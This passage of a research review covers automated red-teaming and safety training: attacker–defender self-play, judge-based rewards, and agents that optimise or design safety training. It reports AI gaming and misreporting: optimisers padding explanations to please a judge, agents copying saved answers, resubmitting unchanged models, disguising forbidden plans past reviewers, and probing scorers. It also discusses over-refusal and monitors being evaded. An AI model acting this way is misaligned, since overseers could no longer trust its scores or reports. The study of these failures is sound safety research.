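| Win rate for general helpfulness | 52.0% | 50.9% | 51.8% |

The main loss in helpfulness was the rise in wrong refusals from 7% to 10%. When a request was harmless, the repaired reward model also preferred the helpful reply slightly less often than before (93.4%, down from 95.2%), and such false alarms make a learner more likely to refuse. Without the examples of harmless requests, the safety score on StrongREJECT rose to 99% but wrong refusals reached 19%, so a developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen the worse assistant.

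Repairing the reward model seems to help. When Liang and colleagues left it unrepaired and trained only the learner, on 3,000 successful attacks, the learner scored 86% on HarmBench. When they repaired both, it scored 91% with only 2,000 samples.

The repaired learner's safety is harder to establish. Three security researchers labelled 100 replies from the search phase and agreed with the grader on every reply it had called safe and 96% of those it had called unsafe. But these replies came from the learner before its repair, and earlier audits found that a judge's accuracy can change with the learner. No comparable human check covers the final safety rates, which come from a language-model judge. According to the paper, the grader is used only in the search phase, which would avoid circularity between finding failures and repairing them, but the judge for the final safety rates is given the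 same instructions. Only a score of 0 counts as safe, so the measure favours flat refusals over careful partial answers.

A second search on the repaired system found failures in 4.3% of cases, down from 63.5%. Grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop, but they could account for much of the remaining 4.3%. Suppose the grader had flagged 60 of the 100 replies that people checked. Agreement of 96% would then mean two or three false alarms among about 42 harmless replies, or nearly 6%, and that rate alone could produce the 4.3%. Liang and colleagues describe the remaining failures as often ambiguous, which fits this explanation.

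There could also be violations that the second search couldn't find. The attacker model sends single messages built from a fixed list of components, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes long conversations and attacks with optimised strings of characters. In the main experiment, the attacker model, the learner, the reward model and the grader were all Qwen models or built on them. Replacing the attacker with a Ministral model gave similar safety rates, and a DeepSeek judge agreed with the grader on at least 97% of the 100 replies. These checks make an error specific to Qwen less likely, but they can't rule out an error that DeepSeek shares.

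### Attacker and learner in training together

ARES never trains its attacker model, but in *self-play* the attacker learns too. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had a single model play both sides. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request from a list that is half harmful and half harmless, and as the defender, it answers the rewritten version. The classifier WildGuard labels whether the request was harmful and whether the reply was harmful or a refusal, treating these as three separate labels. The defender earns rewards for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite rewards, so it also gains when the defender refuses a harmless request, as when the shop's assistant refuses to confirm a delivery date.

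Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simplified game:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

The attacker $\pi_A$ chooses prompts $y_A$ to lower the reward model's score $r_\phi$, and the defender $\pi_D$ chooses replies $y_D$ to raise it. A plain refusal scores zero. At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If the replies to any prompt had a negative average score, the attacker would switch to that prompt and do better. The defender's replies to every prompt therefore score at least zero on average, which the theorem counts as safe.

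This equilibrium resembles the earlier case of an attacker that can reach everything, so the leaks that the judge wrongly passes remain. An average can also hide rare failures, since a prompt that scores 1 nine times in ten and −1 once still averages 0.8. Liu and colleagues don't claim that real training reaches the equilibrium, and they use the theorem mainly as a reason to train both sides.

Their experiments give a better reason. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, where both trained versions also practised on ordinary conversations:

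| | Original | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | 74% | 51% | 37% |
| Attacks that succeed, WildGuard's test | 17% | 12% | 8% |
| Attacks that succeed, "Do Anything Now" prompts | 22% | 10% | 11% |
| Harmless requests that resemble attacks, answered | 99% | 99% | 97% |

Self-play did better on two of these three sets of attacks, but it lowered the share of harmless requests answered by about two percentage points. It also made the attacker less likely to repeat its most successful attack. When an attacker was trained against a fixed learner, GPT-4o classified 86% of its attacks as the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. This makes sense because a learner in training soon learns to resist a repeated attack, so the attacker stops being rewarded for it.

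Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to two parts of this design. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks will necessarily be unsafe as a defender, so they train two separate models. They also reject exactly opposite rewards, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their attacker wins only if the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. They want the defender to answer harmful requests with safe, related information instead of a bare refusal. The shop's assistant, for example, might offer to pass the courier's message on to the customer.

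Their analysis also shows that if the defender could learn a separate response to every input, its best strategy wouldn't depend on the attacker. It would follow the formula given earlier for an attacker model with a KL penalty, with terms for the original model, the reward implied by the judge's choices and the strength of the penalty. The judge alone determines which replies count as good. But a real model can't learn its response to each input separately, so the attacker matters because it determines which inputs the defender practises on.

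Paulus and colleagues use a judge that compares two replies instead of scoring one, partly because they hope this will make the judge harder to exploit. Side-by-side comparison increased exploitation in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, but that experiment used mathematics, and the result may not carry over to refusals. Paulus and colleagues also use the same language model for every judging role, with different instructions for each, so an error in one role could recur in another.

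The attacker can exploit the judge too. Suppose the shop's developers ask the attacker to get Maria Keller's address, but it gets the assistant to write an insult instead. The judge flags the insult, and the attacker earns a reward without testing the rule about addresses. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker trained against a fixed learner kept the original intent in only about 60% of its rewritten requests. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports the same problem, and its method rewards the attacker only if the attack stays similar enough to the original request. Liu and colleagues reward faithful rewriting, and in Paulus and colleagues' system an unfaithful request always loses to a faithful one.

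Other papers have changed what the judge does. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge together with the attacker and the defender, on the grounds that a fixed judge can't keep safety training reliable for long. Training the judge could help it keep up with new kinds of reply, but it needs correct labels from outside the three models, or they could all learn the same mistake. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends the loop to agents that use tools. Its judge reads the agent's whole record of thoughts, tool calls and results, and scores safety and usefulness separately. The judge is instructed to ignore any commands in that record. A similar warning gave no protection in Li and colleagues' tests, though those used different judges and tasks.

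Liu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that their learner didn't simply learn to satisfy WildGuard. First, training with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, produced better results than training with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures, so WildGuard's approval can't explain those gains. Second, separate judges recorded fewer successful adaptive attacks. For the 14-billion-parameter learner, the success rate of one such attack fell from 22% to 11% according to HarmBench's classifier, and that of a longer conversational attack fell from 76% to 66% according to GPT-4o. Third, the learner improved on benchmarks with predefined labels. These labels can establish whether a request should be refused, but some method is still needed to determine whether the reply is a refusal.

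This is good evidence that the learner isn't exploiting a flaw found only in WildGuard. It is weaker evidence that the learner isn't exploiting flaws several judges share, because people didn't read the trained learner's replies in any of the three checks, and earlier measurements found that judges from different companies often miss the same violations. Having people label a few hundred replies that all the judges passed would test this more directly.

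### What went wrong in working systems

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running self-improving agents that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code. In these systems, one language model rewrites another's instructions, a judge scores the results, and the system keeps instructions that score well. The models' weights don't change and the setting differs from safety training, but the optimiser has the same incentive to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task.

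The judge favoured explanations containing certain standard terms, and Wahi's optimiser exploited this by instructing the agent to open every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Nobody had planted this exploitable pattern, whereas researchers had planted one in some of the training experiments.

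The judge also did better during development than it did later. Its scores matched the reference scores 80% of the time on the 15 code repositories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched the reference on 12 of the 15 and on 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting could explain the gap, but so could a change of labeller. Senior engineers had scored only 15 repositories, and a model tuned to agree with them had scored the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that most of the reference scores aren't human. The judge may have matched people less often on new repositories, or it may have disagreed with a model that was itself wrong. Engineers would have to score some of the 39 to find out.

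Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric did not improve its agreement with the reference scores. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. The judge agreed with the reference on five more repositories than in the previous round and three more than with the original instructions, but these results come from single runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, however, reasoning first made a smaller judge more likely to accept near-empty answers.

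Other failures came from the software around the judge. In one early run, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the program couldn't read, and the program silently scored everything 3 out of 5. Human experts tended to give middling scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the broken instructions as the best, and a person discovered the mistake by checking.

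A wrong label caused more direct damage. A data-processing fault had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge counted this as an error, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules. In the shop, one leak mislabelled as allowed could similarly lead an optimiser to remove the rule that would have caught it.

In early runs with access to files, some agents bypassed the task by copying the expected answers from saved results. They scored 47 out of 47 on contract analysis, compared with 32 when the same system ran without file access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

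A mistake in the test set exposed the copying in Wahi's system. One answer key required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do, yet the copying agents passed. Wahi now deliberately includes such impossible cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The shop could similarly include attacks on a customer who doesn't exist. That customer has no real address to obtain, so any reported success must be an invented address or a false alarm.

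Wahi's remedy lets fixed checks overrule the language model that reviews each change. The checks limit the number of edits, look for instructions to read files and confirm that the output format still works. Across about 50 rounds, automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the model's review and then lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Even with the fixed checks, the system still depends on a judge. It keeps a change if the pass rate doesn't fall, and for some tasks a language model decides what passes. The trick with standard terms would have satisfied this rule because it raised the pass rate. Wahi's best evidence that improvements carry over to new cases is also thin. On a set of 100 contracts, the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 used for development and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back, but the second gain amounts to only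 two contracts.

### Automated researchers that repair a model

In Wahi's systems, the optimiser changed only instructions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) at Anthropic let agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 design the safety training itself. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks, and paired each with an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, wrote the code, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and shared their results.

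The agents' score measures how much of the possible improvement on each benchmark $b$ a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A method that raises a safety score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. The system combines results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, a method that closes 50%, 50% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks scores 23% instead of 35%. A method scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark. The system also rejects methods that clearly harm the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

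These choices make it harder to gain by exploiting one scorer, and Chen and colleagues tested whether the variety matters. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, but when they optimised several, the top method for each of the ten failures also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then used Petri, an open-source tool in which a model plays out adversarial conversations with the target. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained model on almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

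People took part mainly as competitors. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts. When scores are noisy, the highest of many overstates how good the method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents.

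Monitors checked all 1,601 attempts for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues report none of them as a final method.

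The 2.4% figure depends heavily on the monitor. After a first scan, Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, and the agents being investigated ran on the same model. If the monitor and the agents share a blind spot about what counts as cheating, the true rate is higher. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitor might catch a smaller share of attempts by an agent that was trying hard to hide them.

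In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt reached 65% on Petri's alignment score with around 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This experiment is closer to real product development than the main ones, but its evidence is weaker because the agent optimised Petri's score directly, so some of the improvement could be specific to Petri. In the main experiments, Petri played no part in choosing methods. The comparison also covers only the ten chosen failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

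### Experiments and developers' own accounts

Published research from a company doesn't establish that its products use the method. Wallace and colleagues state that OpenAI has used trained attacking models in every production model since GPT-5.2, which is more direct evidence of use, though it comes from the developer. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving testers advantages that real attackers lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser thresholds, because an attacker may spend much more effort than testers can. They also warn that training a model on a monitor's verdicts may teach it to hide bad behaviour. Complete loops train on a judge's verdicts, so developers need another measure that they keep out of training.

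The studies differ in how much of their evidence people supplied.

| | People | Fixed rules | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Checked 100 replies from before the repair | Mathematics answers | Graded final safety |
| Liu and colleagues | No part in the three checks for judge exploitation | Predefined labels on some requests | Gave rewards and graded attacks |
| Wahi | Labelled contract clauses and scored 15 repositories | Limits on edits and format | Scored 39 repositories, graded free-form work and reviewed changes |
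| Chen and colleagues | Proposed 30 competing methods | Some safety benchmarks | Graded other benchmarks and confirmed cheating |

Persuasion doesn't work on fixed rules, but they can make the same error every time. One of Wahi's rules marked correct quotations as failures because the quotations left out standard wording.

Controlled experiments are better for finding causes. When Liang and colleagues replaced their adaptive search with uniform sampling, the safety rate on HarmBench fell from 95% to 88%, which shows how much the adaptive search contributed. Wahi has no comparable test for most of his changes. But controlled experiments mostly find the failures that their design allows. Nobody testing a chatbot without file access would have discovered that agents copy saved answers, and few researchers would have thought to test a program that silently enters a score of 3.

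Wahi's account is good evidence that these failures happen in working systems, but not of how often. He recorded the failures he came across while doing other work, all the models came from one family, and outsiders can't examine the internal systems. His account may also leave out failures that nobody noticed, which are the kind a misleading judge would be most likely to produce. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so others can repeat the experiments on open models. Outsiders can't do the same for the early version of Opus 4.8 unless Anthropic gives them access to that model or to a sample of its replies.
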